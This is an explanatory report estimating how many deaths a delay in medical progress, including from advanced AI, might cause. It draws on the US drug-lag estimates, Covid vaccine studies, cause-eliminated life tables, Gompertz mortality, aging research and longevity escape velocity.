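The delay is measured in years, and avertable deaths are counted per year around the arrival date. The argument for speed could fail if AI never produces the treatments or if another route produces them sooner, and the probability accounts for both. This probability is for the case without a delay, and the formula assumes that AI would still come first with one. That assumption is reasonable for a one-year delay if AI would otherwise be ten years ahead, but delays of decades require applying the cap separately.

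If the pass-through and the probability are both 1, and 55 million deaths a year are avertable, the estimate for a one-day delay is about 150,000 deaths, which is the slogan's figure. Halving both the pass-through and the probability would cut the estimate to a quarter of that.

Multiplying by a probability gives an average over possible futures, and the actual toll could be far from that average. Suppose a one-year delay has a pass-through of 1, the avertable deaths are 54 million a year, and AI has a 50% chance of bringing the treatments first. The formula gives 27 million extra deaths, but the delay would cause either 54 million or none.

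## How deaths from past medical delays have been estimated

Researchers have estimated the deaths caused by several past delays in medicine. This is much easier than estimating the effects of a delay in AI, because the drug or vaccine already existed and trials had measured what it does. Their estimates still differ several-fold, mostly because they made different assumptions about what would have happened without the delay.

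### Heart drugs and the US drug lag

Until 1962, drug companies in the United States had to show only that a new drug was safe. The sedative thalidomide then caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe, and Congress responded by also requiring proof that new drugs work. In the following years, many drugs reached patients later in the US than in Britain. Critics called this delay the "drug lag" and blamed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the two countries from 1962 to early 1979 and reported that three to four times as many new drugs were available exclusively in Britain as exclusively in the US (Wardell 1979, *Rx*). Of the drugs introduced in both countries, about twice as many came to Britain first.

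In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, Gieringer (1985) used a rule to convert such delays into deaths. If a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a one-year delay results in 1,000 deaths. This is the shift calculation with a pass-through of 1.

The best-known example concerns beta-blockers, drugs that reduce the strain on the heart. In November 1981, the FDA approved the beta-blocker timolol for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a published trial showed that it lowered mortality. The FDA estimated that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 Americans a year, so Gieringer attributed about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths to the seven-month delay. Wardell, however, had cited clinical evidence for beta-blockers from as early as 1974. Counting the delay from that year, Gieringer estimated 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

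The second estimate is twelve times the first only because it uses a different starting date; the drug, the patients and the yearly benefit are the same. To save those additional lives, the FDA would have had to approve the treatment on the evidence available in 1974. Gieringer chose this example knowing that the drug worked, but a regulator that accepted such early evidence for beta-blockers would presumably accept it for other drugs too, including some that later trials would show to be useless or harmful.

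Earlier approval also saves lives only if doctors prescribe the drug. Another beta-blocker, propranolol, had been on the American market since 1968, and doctors could legally have prescribed it to heart attack patients. Gieringer concedes this in a footnote but says that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. They can be slow with approved uses as well. In the early 1960s, only 12% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control, and blood pressure drugs weren't widely used until a public education campaign more than a decade after the first approvals. If doctors had been equally slow to adopt timolol, earlier approval would have saved far fewer people than the rule suggests.

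The FDA cited another beta-blocker, practolol, as a toxic drug that the lag had kept away from Americans. Wardell replied that practolol, if used optimally after heart attacks, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year with an acceptable level of harm. According to Gieringer, the British had used it for 250,000 patient-years before discovering its side effects, and about 1,000 people filed claims, 100 of them for severe injuries. Wardell may well have been right about heart patients, but his 10,000 lives can't be added to those attributed to timolol, because the two drugs would have saved largely the same people.

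Wardell also describes a delay in research, which is closer to a pause in AI. In 1969, an FDA reviewer prevented the company Squibb from testing whether aspirin protects people who have already had a heart attack. Five years later, the National Institutes of Health began a $16 million trial to answer the same question. Wardell was writing before the results came in, so he could say only that the delay would prove extremely harmful if aspirin worked.

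### Adding up all drugs, and the harm avoided

Gieringer also made an estimate for new drugs as a whole. He examined 11 causes of death, including stroke, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and asked medical experts how much of the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 was due to drugs. His best guess was a reduction of 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people. If every new drug had come a year late, the death rate each year would have been what it should have been the year before. Over ten years, the extra deaths equal the improvement over a decade multiplied by the population, then about 200 million. For the lower figure:

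(50 ÷ 27 × 10) per 100,000 × 200 million ≈ 37,000 extra deaths per decade.

The higher figure gives about 76,000. Gieringer estimated 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, based on the FDA taking 8 to 19 months to approve important drugs.

He warned that the estimate might be too high, because the benefits of a drug don't depend entirely on its approval date. It might also be too low, because it leaves out disability and any drugs that regulation kept off the market altogether. Most of the gains came from drugs approved before 1962, when approval was quick, so the estimate depends on the assumption that later drugs would do as much good.

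Others have since reported larger figures for Gieringer's estimate than he gave. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) credits him with an estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of deaths from delay. He estimated tens of thousands per decade, which would reach hundreds of thousands only at the top of his range and over about two decades.

Gieringer weighed these deaths against the casualties from drug accidents that American caution had prevented. By comparing the US with countries that approved drugs more freely, he estimated that it had prevented 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 at most, including people disabled as well as killed. If the FDA had approved thalidomide, the drug might have harmed 10,000 to 19,000 babies in the US alone.

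Gieringer thinks the US escaped widespread harm from thalidomide largely by luck. The drug caused no visible birth defects in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, so more laboratory tests might not have revealed the danger. The FDA's delay helped because thalidomide was already in use in other countries, and doctors in Germany noticed the defects while the FDA was still considering the application. Still, Seidman (1977) notes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 20,000 Americans received thalidomide as an experimental drug, and ten babies in the US were born with deformities as a result.

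People still disagree about whether the 1962 drug law did more good than harm. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* (Nightingale, 1981), an account by an FDA official, reports that an outside panel found the approval system fundamentally sound in 1977 but wanted the FDA to run it much better. An article published by the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, calls the law a worse disaster than thalidomide. Because of the law, companies never tried to sell some drugs, and neither side can count how many people those drugs would have harmed or saved.

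Economists have more recently studied a policy that shortened delays. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA review applications faster. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that quicker access saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. This comparison is better than Gieringer's because it measures gains and losses in the same unit, although the economists derived the gain from drug sales rather than from a count of deaths. It supports faster reviews, but companies still had to run the trials, so it is weak evidence for approving drugs before trials are finished.

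### Covid vaccines

The largest estimates of lives saved by a new treatment are for the Covid vaccines. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), Watson, Barnsley and colleagues modeled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. For each one, they adjusted the rate of transmission over time until the model produced about as many deaths as had occurred. They then reran the model with the same transmission but no vaccines, and took the difference in deaths between the two runs as the number averted.

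"Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination" estimated from officially reported Covid deaths that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. Many countries missed a large share of their Covid deaths, so the researchers repeated the calculation with excess deaths, the number above what would be expected in a normal year. This raised the total to 19.8 million, and the estimate for low-income countries from 20,000 to 180,000. Excess deaths are a better measure where registration is poor, but for many of those countries they are also estimated with a model.

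John Ioannidis, Stefania Boccia and colleagues estimated in 2025 that vaccines averted 2.5 million deaths from 2020 to 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4.0 million (Scimex, *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*). That is an eighth of the higher estimate by Watson and colleagues, which covers a period about a quarter as long. HealthDay (2025) gives the result as one death averted per 5,400 doses, compared with about one per 280 in the excess-death version of the earlier study. Later doses probably averted fewer deaths each, since many went to people who already had some immunity, but that cannot explain why the total for four years is lower than the total for one.

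The gap has to come from the assumed path without vaccines. Leaving aside the protection of people who had no vaccine themselves, the number of deaths averted is roughly the product of four things:

- how many people had no immunity when they were vaccinated
- their chance of later catching the virus without the vaccine
- the share of infected people who would die
- the share of those deaths that the vaccine prevents

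Halving each of the first three factors would turn 19.8 million into 2.5 million. The real studies are more complicated, but moderate disagreements about infection, fatality and prior immunity are enough to produce an eightfold gap.

Watson and colleagues kept transmission the same in their model runs with and without vaccines because they could not predict how people and governments would have behaved without them. By late 2021, people in many rich countries were meeting again because they had been vaccinated. In the run without vaccines, they meet just as often without that protection, and very many die. Governments would probably have kept or restored restrictions instead, and frightened people would have stayed at home. Some of the 19.8 million deaths would therefore not have happened even without a vaccine, though avoiding them would have meant more months of lockdown. Watson and colleagues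 found that vaccines had the largest effects in countries that vaccinated many people and relaxed their restrictions.

Assuming a lower fatality rate reduces the estimate of deaths averted in two ways, because future infections are less deadly and more people are already immune when the vaccine arrives. If a country has recorded 100,000 Covid deaths, 10 million people have had the virus if it kills 1% of those it infects, but 40 million have had it if it kills 0.25%. Watson and colleagues confirmed that higher fatality rates would increase their estimate. In some scenarios, their estimate would also increase if they assumed that the Delta variant, which spread in 2021, could more easily reinfect people who had recovered. EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* (2025) reports that, in the study by Ioannidis and colleagues, more than 80% of the people saved were vaccinated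 before they had ever been infected. Their total is therefore sensitive to how many people had caught the virus before their first dose.

The higher estimate implies a fatality rate that can be roughly calculated. Adding the 19.8 million averted deaths to the 18.0 million excess deaths that had occurred by December 2021 gives 37.8 million, or 0.6% of the 6.3 billion people in the model. To cause that many deaths, the virus would have had to kill 0.6% of the people it infected if everyone had caught it once by then, or 1.2% if only half had. Reinfections would lower these figures somewhat.

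Other studies suggest that the true number lies between the two estimates. CIDRAP's *Study: COVID vaccines saved 1.6 million lives in Europe* reports a WHO network's analysis of 34 European countries up to March 2023. About 60% of those lives were saved after the Omicron variant took over, around the end of 2021, which leaves some 640,000 before then. For WHO's whole European region, Watson and colleagues estimate 4.3 or 5.8 million lives saved by December 2021. They cover more countries and include indirect protection, but these differences probably account for only part of the gap. On the other hand, a world total of 2.5 million seems too low, because it would leave only 0.9 million for everywhere outside the 34 European countries, including India and the United States.

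### Vaccines that arrived late in poor countries

The uneven distribution of Covid vaccines is an example of a delay after a treatment exists. COVAX, an international program for sharing vaccines, aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, and WHO set a target of 40% for every country. Watson and colleagues modelled a faster rollout in each country that fell short, so that it just met the target. They estimated that meeting the COVAX target would have averted 156,900 more deaths than the actual rollout did, and meeting the WHO target 599,300 more. Low-income countries account for 200,000 of those 599,300 deaths, more than the vaccines actually averted there that year.

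These scenarios assume additional doses, whereas a study of 141 countries estimated what would have happened if governments had shared the existing doses in proportion to population. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, vaccines averted about 2.4 million deaths from January to August 2021, and equal sharing would have averted roughly 670,000 more. That figure is net of the additional deaths in rich countries, where some people would have waited longer for a vaccine.

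Sharing vaccines equally would have saved more people but reduced the economic value of the lives saved by $1.8 trillion, so whether it would have been better depends on how lives are valued. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* explains that the researchers based the value of a life on what people in each country would pay to reduce their risk of death, with values ranging from $60,000 in Afghanistan to $9.4 million in Switzerland.

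To meet WHO's target, the low-income countries that missed it would have had to vaccinate nearly twelve times as many people as they did. That would have required more doses, clinics able to give them, and people willing to accept them. The number of deaths also depends on when a delay happens. A month's delay just before the Delta wave in India would have caused far more deaths than a month's delay after it, so Gieringer's rule works poorly for epidemics. It works better for heart disease and aging, which kill at a steadier rate.

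### Applying the method to AI

Anyone estimating deaths from a delay in advanced AI lacks most of what these researchers knew. Nobody knows what treatments advanced AI would produce, how well they would work or when they would arrive. Timolol had passed a trial before anyone estimated the deaths caused by its late approval, but AI's treatments might fail, and the probability in the formula for extra deaths has to account for that.

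An estimate also has to account for how people would respond to a delay. If governments paused AI, they might spend more on ordinary medical research, just as they might have extended lockdowns if there had been no vaccine. An estimate that held everything else fixed would then overstate the extra deaths.

A narrow range from one model does little to protect against such mistakes. For deaths prevented by Covid vaccines, Watson and colleagues gave an interval of 19.1 to 20.4 million around their higher estimate, far above the 1.4 to 4.0 million of Ioannidis and colleagues. For AI, calculating the toll under several assumptions about what would happen without the delay is more informative, and the results will probably differ by more than the eightfold gap between the vaccine estimates.

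## What curing diseases and slowing aging would do to death rates

Treatments from advanced AI might cure particular diseases, slow aging or reverse it. Curing diseases one at a time would extend lives less than one might expect from their death tolls. Cancer causes more than one in six of the world's deaths, but a perfect cure would lengthen the average life in a rich country by only about three years. People who no longer die of cancer still face heart disease, stroke, dementia and other causes of death, which demographers call competing risks.

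To estimate the effect of a cure, demographers build a cause-eliminated life table. They subtract one disease's deaths from the death rate at each age, leave all other rates unchanged, and recalculate life expectancy. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare puts life expectancy at birth in 2025 at 81.35 years for men and 87.33 for women. In *特定死因を除去した場合の平均余命の延びの推移*, it calculates how much longer people would live if particular causes of death were eliminated one at a time. Adnkronos' *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025* (2026) gives the shares of Japanese people who would die of each disease, and *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013) gives the American figures.

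| Population and disease | Share who would die of it | Gain in life expectancy without it | Gain per person spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese men, cancer | 25.4% | 3.07 years | 12 years |
| Japanese women, cancer | 19.0% | 2.66 years | 14 years |
| Japanese men, heart disease | 13.6% | 1.36 years | 10 years |
| Americans, heart disease | 31% | almost 4 years | just under 13 years |
| Americans, cancer | 22% | more than 3 years | about 14 years |

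The last column divides the gain by the share of people who would have died of the disease, since everyone else gains nothing. A Japanese man saved from cancer by a cure lives about 12 years longer on average before dying of something else.

Older patients gain less from a cure. Eliminating cancer would give a 90-year-old Japanese man about six more months. The gain also depends on what else people die of. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* reports that the gain for Japanese men from eliminating cancer rose from 2.02 years in 1965 to 3.84 in 1995, probably in part because fewer of them were dying of stroke first. *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that preventing every cancer death between the ages of 30 and 69, about half of all cancer deaths, would add 1.16 years to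 life expectancy worldwide.

These tables assume that removing one cause of death leaves the death rates from others unchanged. But *Competing risks to breast cancer mortality in Catalonia* points out that smoking and excess weight contribute to both cancer and heart disease. A treatment that acted on a shared risk factor would therefore save more people than the tables suggest. On the other hand, the tables could overstate the benefit of a cure if the people it saves are frailer than others their age.

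### The Gompertz pattern

In 1825, the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. As a rule of thumb, the mortality hazard doubles every eight years or so from about age 30:

hazard at age *x* = hazard at 30 × 2^((*x* − 30)/8).

The doubling time varies between populations. The Human Life-Table Database's *Abridged Life Tables for Japan, 2024* puts men's chance of dying within a year at 15.2% at age 90 and 33.3% at 98, slightly more than double. Biologists disagree about the reason for the pattern. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* describes one theory, that the body's capacity to remove damage becomes saturated with age.

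The rule explains why single cures add so little. If a cure removes a share *s* of deaths at every age, everyone's hazard becomes that of a person

8 × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) years younger.

Preventing a quarter of deaths, roughly cancer's share among Japanese men, would add 3.3 years to life expectancy, close to the published gain of 3.07. To give people the death rates of those eight years younger, medicine would have to prevent half of all deaths at every age. Another eight years would require preventing half of the remaining deaths.

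Each cure is worth more when more diseases have already been cured. In *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026) sorted 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do most harm. One group, which includes heart disease, dementia and type 2 diabetes, becomes steadily more harmful with age. Eliminating this group would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy, compared with 3.3 years for the diseases that mainly harm infants. By 2100, eliminating it would also add 10.7 times as many years of healthy life as reducing it by a quarter, compared with four times as many if the benefit were proportional to the reduction.

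Even so, global life expectancy would rise only to a little over 90, because old people would remain vulnerable to infections and other causes that Ashwin and colleagues put in different groups. A 95-year-old with a healthy heart and brain could still die of pneumonia.

### Making people younger, or slowing their aging

Suppose a treatment makes every adult biologically eight years younger. A woman of 70 then has the death rate of a woman of 62, which is half her previous rate. She ages at the normal speed afterward, so her death rate returns to its pre-treatment level when she is 78. Without the treatment, it would have doubled by then. At every later age, her death rate is still half of what it would have been.

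Kuruc and Manley's *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging* considers a hypothetical treatment that delays decline by 20 years. By the eight-year rule, it would reduce adult death rates by more than 80% once everyone had the full benefit. About 53 million of the 60 million people who died in 2023 were 25 or older. If everyone had the treatment, roughly 27 million fewer people would die in the first year.

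A treatment that only slows aging from now on would lower death rates gradually. Suppose it halves the speed of aging, so that people's hazard doubles every 16 years instead of every eight. An 85-year-old man's hazard is unchanged on the first day. After *t* years, it is 2^(−*t*/16) times what it would otherwise have been. It is about 4% lower after one year, 29% lower after eight, and 50% lower after sixteen, though he will very probably have died by then. Over the first year, the average reduction is about 2%, or 1.1 million deaths worldwide.

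How much life each treatment adds depends on a person's age. The estimates below use the death rate of Japanese men at 90 and assume that it doubles with every eight years of age.

| Age at treatment | Eight years younger | Aging at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 8 more years | about 31 more years |
| 60 | about 6 more years | about 9 more years |
| 90 | about 3 more years | about 8 more months |

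Making a man of 90 biologically eight years younger adds only about three years to his life expectancy, because a man of 82 already has a high risk of dying. Slowing aging helps young people far more, since most of their aging is ahead of them, but most people who die in the next decade or two will already be old. A treatment that reverses some aging would therefore reduce deaths during that period much more than one that slows it.

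### Where the figure of 1,400 years comes from

The life expectancy of 1,400 years in Bostrom's paper is the area under the survival curve e^(−*mt*) when the hazard *m* stays at 0.07% a year:

∫₀^∞ e^(−*mt*) d*t* = 1/*m* = 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years.

At this rate, 93% of people would live at least another century. Half would die within about 990 years, but the average remaining lifespan would be longer because a few people would live for many thousands of years.

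The result depends heavily on the hazard. Bostrom's range of 0.05–0.08% a year gives 1,250 to 2,000 years. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of calculation with Swiss death rates in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*. Half the population would still be alive after 1,759 years at the hazard of a 30-year-old, and after 10,395 years at that of an eight-year-old.

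Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure because most deaths among healthy young adults come from accidents and other external causes, which superintelligence could also reduce. But the biological assumptions behind the figure are optimistic. Treatment would have to bring everyone, including people with chronic illnesses, to the death rate of healthy young people in rich countries and keep them there for centuries, though nobody has lived past 122. The figure also depends on war and pandemics being no more dangerous over the next thousand years than they are to young adults in rich countries now.

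These assumptions have little effect on the number of deaths in the first few decades. After 30 years, 98.5% of people would still be alive at an annual hazard of 0.05%, and 97.6% at 0.08%. Survival in later centuries matters much more when converting deaths into years of life lost.

### Evidence that treatments can slow aging

Animal species age at very different speeds, so evolution can greatly change the rate of aging. Kuruc and Manley note that naked mole rats can stay in perfect health ten times as long as most other rodents. An isolated population of opossums with fewer predators evolved slower aging within a few thousand years.

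In the laboratory, eating less lengthens life in many species. William Mair, who studies the biology of aging, says in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that worms, flies and mice live longer and develop cancer and heart disease later when they eat 20–30% fewer calories. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*.

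Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, has the best replicated effect on lifespan of any drug tested in mice. The Interventions Testing Program, an American project that runs each experiment at three laboratories, reported in 2009 that rapamycin extended life even when mice first received it at about 20 months, well into middle age. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% for females and 9% for males. Kuruc and Manley cite a 25% increase in the healthy lifespan of mice and write that rapamycin has lengthened healthy life in every animal model tested.

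Lisonia Gkioni, Linda Partridge and colleagues reported in 2025 that giving mice rapamycin and the cancer drug trametinib together lengthened their median lifespan by roughly 30%, more than either drug did alone.

Partial reprogramming comes closest to reversing aging. Researchers briefly activate some of the genes that can turn adult cells back into stem cells, aiming to make the cells younger while preserving their function. In 2024, Carolina Cano Macip and colleagues reported that a gene therapy of this kind doubled the remaining life of very old mice. But the untreated mice lived only about nine more weeks, so the treated ones gained little more than two months.

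Mice are an imperfect guide to people. Many laboratory mice die of cancer, so a drug that mainly delayed tumors would lengthen their lives considerably, but a complete cure for cancer would lengthen human lives by only about three years on average. Kuruc and Manley acknowledge that humans already have much better defenses against cellular damage than mice do, but they see no reason in principle why medicine couldn't improve those defenses further.

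As of late 2026, nobody has shown that any treatment lengthens human life by slowing aging. Efimov and colleagues wrote in June that actual longevity therapies had yet to appear. Kuruc and Manley see evidence of delayed aging in some human studies, but not of longer lives. Mair says there are no definitive human data on eating less, because a conclusive study would have to follow hundreds of people for their whole lives.

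### The case for limits

The demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues made the best-known recent argument for a limit in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024). They studied the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains had slowed markedly since 1990. On average, only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born in these places were expected to reach 100. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most major causes of death.

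Olshansky and colleagues also calculated how far death rates must fall to add one year to life expectancy. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, a Lifespan.io article, gives their figures as 9.5% for men, going from 82 to 83, and 20.3% for women, going from 88 to 89. The Gompertz rule gives about 8%, so the figure for men is plausible, but the one for women looks too high. Eliminating cancer, which causes about 19% of Japanese women's deaths, would add 2.66 years, much more than the roughly one year that the 20.3% figure implies. Cancer tends to kill earlier than other diseases of old age, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

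Other demographers also find a slowdown. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* predicts that life expectancy will improve 37–52% more slowly for people born from 1939 to 2000 than it did for those born from 1900 to 1938. Most of the earlier gains came from preventing deaths among the young, which are now rare in rich countries.

The slowdown in life expectancy gains may be partly social rather than biological. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) examined 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Life expectancy kept rising in the regions where it was highest, by about 2.5 months a year for men and 1.5 for women, but gains fell sharply in the regions that were already behind. If people everywhere were approaching a biological limit, the leading regions should have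 slowed first.

Several researchers replied that Olshansky's data can't show what treatments for aging would do, because nobody used any during the period studied. Aubrey de Grey agreed that life expectancy would not rise by more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs, but objected that the paper gave no basis for calling such breakthroughs implausible. Mair made a similar point. Olshansky and colleagues write that the limits "are not brick walls for longevity". In an earlier essay, *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?*, Olshansky argued that even moderately slowing aging would greatly improve health. The two sides mostly agree that curing one disease after another will bring smaller and smaller gains in life expectancy, but disagree about whether anyone will find a way to treat aging itself.

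Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, adds that very old people may die earlier than necessary because doctors treat them less thoroughly. When a death certificate gives "old age" as the cause, he argues, doctors neither diagnosed nor treated the disease responsible. In Japan, old age is now the most common cause of death for women, ahead of cancer.

Efimov and colleagues modeled how long people would live if medicine removed every cause of aging except somatic mutations, the changes in DNA that accumulate in the body's cells during life. These mutations may be especially hard to undo. In the model, they kill about 0.24% of the brain's neurons and 0.26% of heart muscle cells each year. The body hardly replaces these cells, so the organ eventually has too few left and fails. The liver and airways replace the cells they lose and last for thousands of years. With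 all four tissues in the model, half the population would die by age 156, or by an age between 146 and 194 depending on how closely aging in one organ follows aging in another.

The model is only a rough guide. The chance that a mutation kills a cell is the hardest quantity to estimate, and the researchers chose a value near the high end of the plausible range, which shortens the predicted lifespan. But the model counts only mutations that kill cells, not those that cause cancer, so the true limit could be lower. It also assumes that nobody finds a way to replace neurons or reduce mutations. Efimov and colleagues suggest that replacing neurons might be the only way for people to live past 150.

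A limit of about 150 years on human lifespan would rule out a life expectancy of 1,400, but it would hardly change the number of deaths that a treatment could postpone in its first decades, because almost everyone alive is more than 50 years short of it. A failure to rejuvenate people at all would matter much more. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks and a co-author doubt that reprogramming or any other leading proposal can hold back aging without serious side effects, because the body's systems depend on one another in complex ways.

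### Avertable deaths under three outcomes

The estimates below apply lower death rates to the number of people who died in 2023, assuming everyone had the treatment. The first scenario is a set of cures that eliminates cancer and halves deaths from heart disease and stroke. The second is a treatment that halves the speed of aging, and the third is one that returns adults to the health of young people. For comparison, the table also includes the treatment that makes everyone eight years younger.

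| Outcome | Deaths postponed per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer cured, cardiovascular deaths halved | 20 million | 55,000 |
| Aging at half speed, first year | 1.1 million | 3,000 |
| Aging at half speed, after 10 years | 19 million | 51,000 |
| Aging at half speed, after 20 years | 31 million | 84,000 |
| Everyone eight years younger | 27 million | 73,000 |
| Aging reversed | 45–50 million | 123,000–137,000 |

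Estimates of the deaths that reversing aging would prevent range from all deaths from non-communicable diseases to all deaths in excess of the young-adult death rate, excluding children under five. Only reversing aging would prevent close to the slogan's 150,000 deaths a day, and the evidence for this outcome is the weakest because it comes mainly from experiments on animals.

The figures for cures and slower aging will be too high in later years, because the people treatment saves will begin to die of other causes. Judging by Japanese and American life tables, the 20 million people cures would save in the first year would live roughly another decade on average, and many would die sooner than that.

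## Longevity escape velocity and who would reach it

A treatment that adds ten years to someone's life also gives researchers ten more years to find a better one. If better treatments kept arriving in time, a patient might never die of aging, even if each treatment only postponed it. Aubrey de Grey proposed this in *Escape Velocity* (2004), an essay in *PLoS Biology*. He was reviewing a book on the economics of longevity that predicted only modest gains in lifespan. He replied that even a 30% increase in healthy lifespan would give the first patients another 20 years to benefit from the next therapies.

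De Grey compared aging to falling off a cliff while wearing a jet pack. Weak thrust only delays the impact, but enough thrust lifts the person away from the ground. He called the rate of progress needed to escape "actuarial escape velocity". In a 2006 talk, published as *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), he used the name that has lasted, "longevity escape velocity". The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) describes it as the moment when science stops us from getting older. De Grey's original definition is more exact and concerns the risk of death.

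### What has to rise by a year per year

Longevity escape velocity is the state in which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. If a woman of 70 can expect 18 more years, then at 71 she must still be able to expect at least 18. (Strictly, a little less than a year is enough, because she has survived a year in which some people her age died. At 90, the ordinary loss is only three or four months a year.)

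De Grey's definition uses death rates and avoids this complication. By the rule that the mortality hazard doubles every eight years of age, a person's hazard rises by about 9% a year. To cancel that rise, the hazard at every age must fall each year by

1 − 2^(−1/8) ≈ 8.3%.

De Grey rounds this to 10%. He complained that the book's authors had never asked what would happen if death rates fell by more than 2% a year. A 2% fall lowers a person's death rate to that of someone about 2.8 months younger, so escape velocity requires progress roughly four times as fast.

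If death rates fell equally at all ages, life expectancy at birth would also rise by about a year per year at escape velocity. But it can rise that fast when nobody is near escape velocity, partly because more children survive. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, a 2025 study by José Andrade and colleagues, gives an example in which people born in 1902 lived 1.08 years longer on average than those born in 1901. Lower death rates after age 60 accounted for only 0.20 years of that gain, while lower death rates in the first five years of life accounted for 0.40.

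People also disagree about whether life expectancy should include the effects of treatments that do not exist yet. *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1* defines escape velocity as the minimum rate of medical progress that raises a person's life expectancy by one year every year. A commenter on its sequel, *Aging research and population ethics*, preferred to calculate life expectancy from current death rates, because a figure that includes future advances can become infinite. Using current rates also lets demographers check whether life expectancy rose by at least a year in a given year, although one such year would not guarantee another.

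### Repairing damage faster than it builds up

Chris Phoenix and de Grey simulated the idea in *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns* (2007). They assumed that people age because metabolism causes molecular and cellular damage, and that different kinds of damage interact. The model closely reproduced the ages at which people die in populations well protected from causes unrelated to age. They then added therapies, mainly ones that repair damage rather than slow its accumulation. They concluded that once therapies passed a threshold of effectiveness, a plausible rate of further improvement could extend life indefinitely.

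A simpler calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a person gains one unit of damage a year from the age of 30, and so has 40 units at 70. The first therapies then remove half the kinds of damage and keep them from returning, but do nothing about the rest. The person has 20 units left, the same as an untreated person of 50, and gains only half a unit a year.

At 90, the patient has 30 units. New therapies clear half of the remaining kinds, which leaves 15 units, and damage now builds up by a quarter of a unit a year. The patient would therefore return to 40 units at age 190 instead of 110. Each round of therapies allows more time to develop the next. De Grey makes the same point in *The Singularity and the Methuselarity* (2009), where he predicts a threshold, the "Methuselarity", after which the necessary rate of improvement declines.

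This arithmetic assumes that only total damage matters. If one kind of damage can kill by itself, clearing the others helps much less. De Grey said in 2006 that some parts of aging must all be solved, because people are "only as strong as our weakest link", but that partly solving others buys time. The 2007 model's match to real ages at death is evidence about how damage leads to death, but much weaker evidence about what repair would do, because nobody in those populations had received repair therapies. The match therefore cannot show how much of aging is of each sort.

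### People aged 50, 70 and 90

Suppose the first therapies make everyone biologically 20 years younger, equally good new ones arrive every 20 years, and people age at the normal speed between treatments. On average, the therapies then reverse one year of aging per year. The 20 years for the first therapies is de Grey's figure, while the size and timing of the later gains are assumptions. The figures below again use the death rate of Japanese men at 90 and the eight-year doubling rule.

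| Age when therapies begin | Biological age after treatment | Chance of living to the second generation of therapies | Chance of being alive after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 95% | 78% |
| 70 | 50 | 76% | 25% |
| 90 | 70 | 21% | 0.04% |

After treatment, the 90-year-old has to live from a biological age of 70 to 90 again, and only about one person in five survives those 20 years. The survivors then have to repeat this every 20 years. Escape velocity stops the risk of death from rising over the long run, but at 90 the risk is already high. If medicine froze everyone's risk of death at its first-day level, the average remaining life would be 194 years at 50, 34 years at 70 and 6 years at 90.

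A smooth fall of 10% a year in death rates, de Grey's own figure, gives similar odds. If it continued forever, about 76% of the 50-year-olds and 21% of the 70-year-olds would escape death altogether, but only about one in 7,000 of the 90-year-olds. (This lets the risk of accidents shrink toward zero too, so it is too generous in the very long run.)

The oldest people need either a stronger first treatment or an earlier second one. A first treatment that made a 90-year-old 40 years younger would give them the same odds as the 70-year-old in the table. A delay in the second treatment would hurt the oldest people most. If it arrived after 30 years instead of 20, 48% of the 70-year-olds would live to receive it, but fewer than 2% of the 90-year-olds would.

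De Grey reached a similar conclusion in 2004. He wrote that people who receive the first therapies only just in time would probably live no more than 20–30 years longer than their parents, because they would spend many years frail and at high risk of death. Slightly younger people would never become that frail. He estimated that the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only 5–10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

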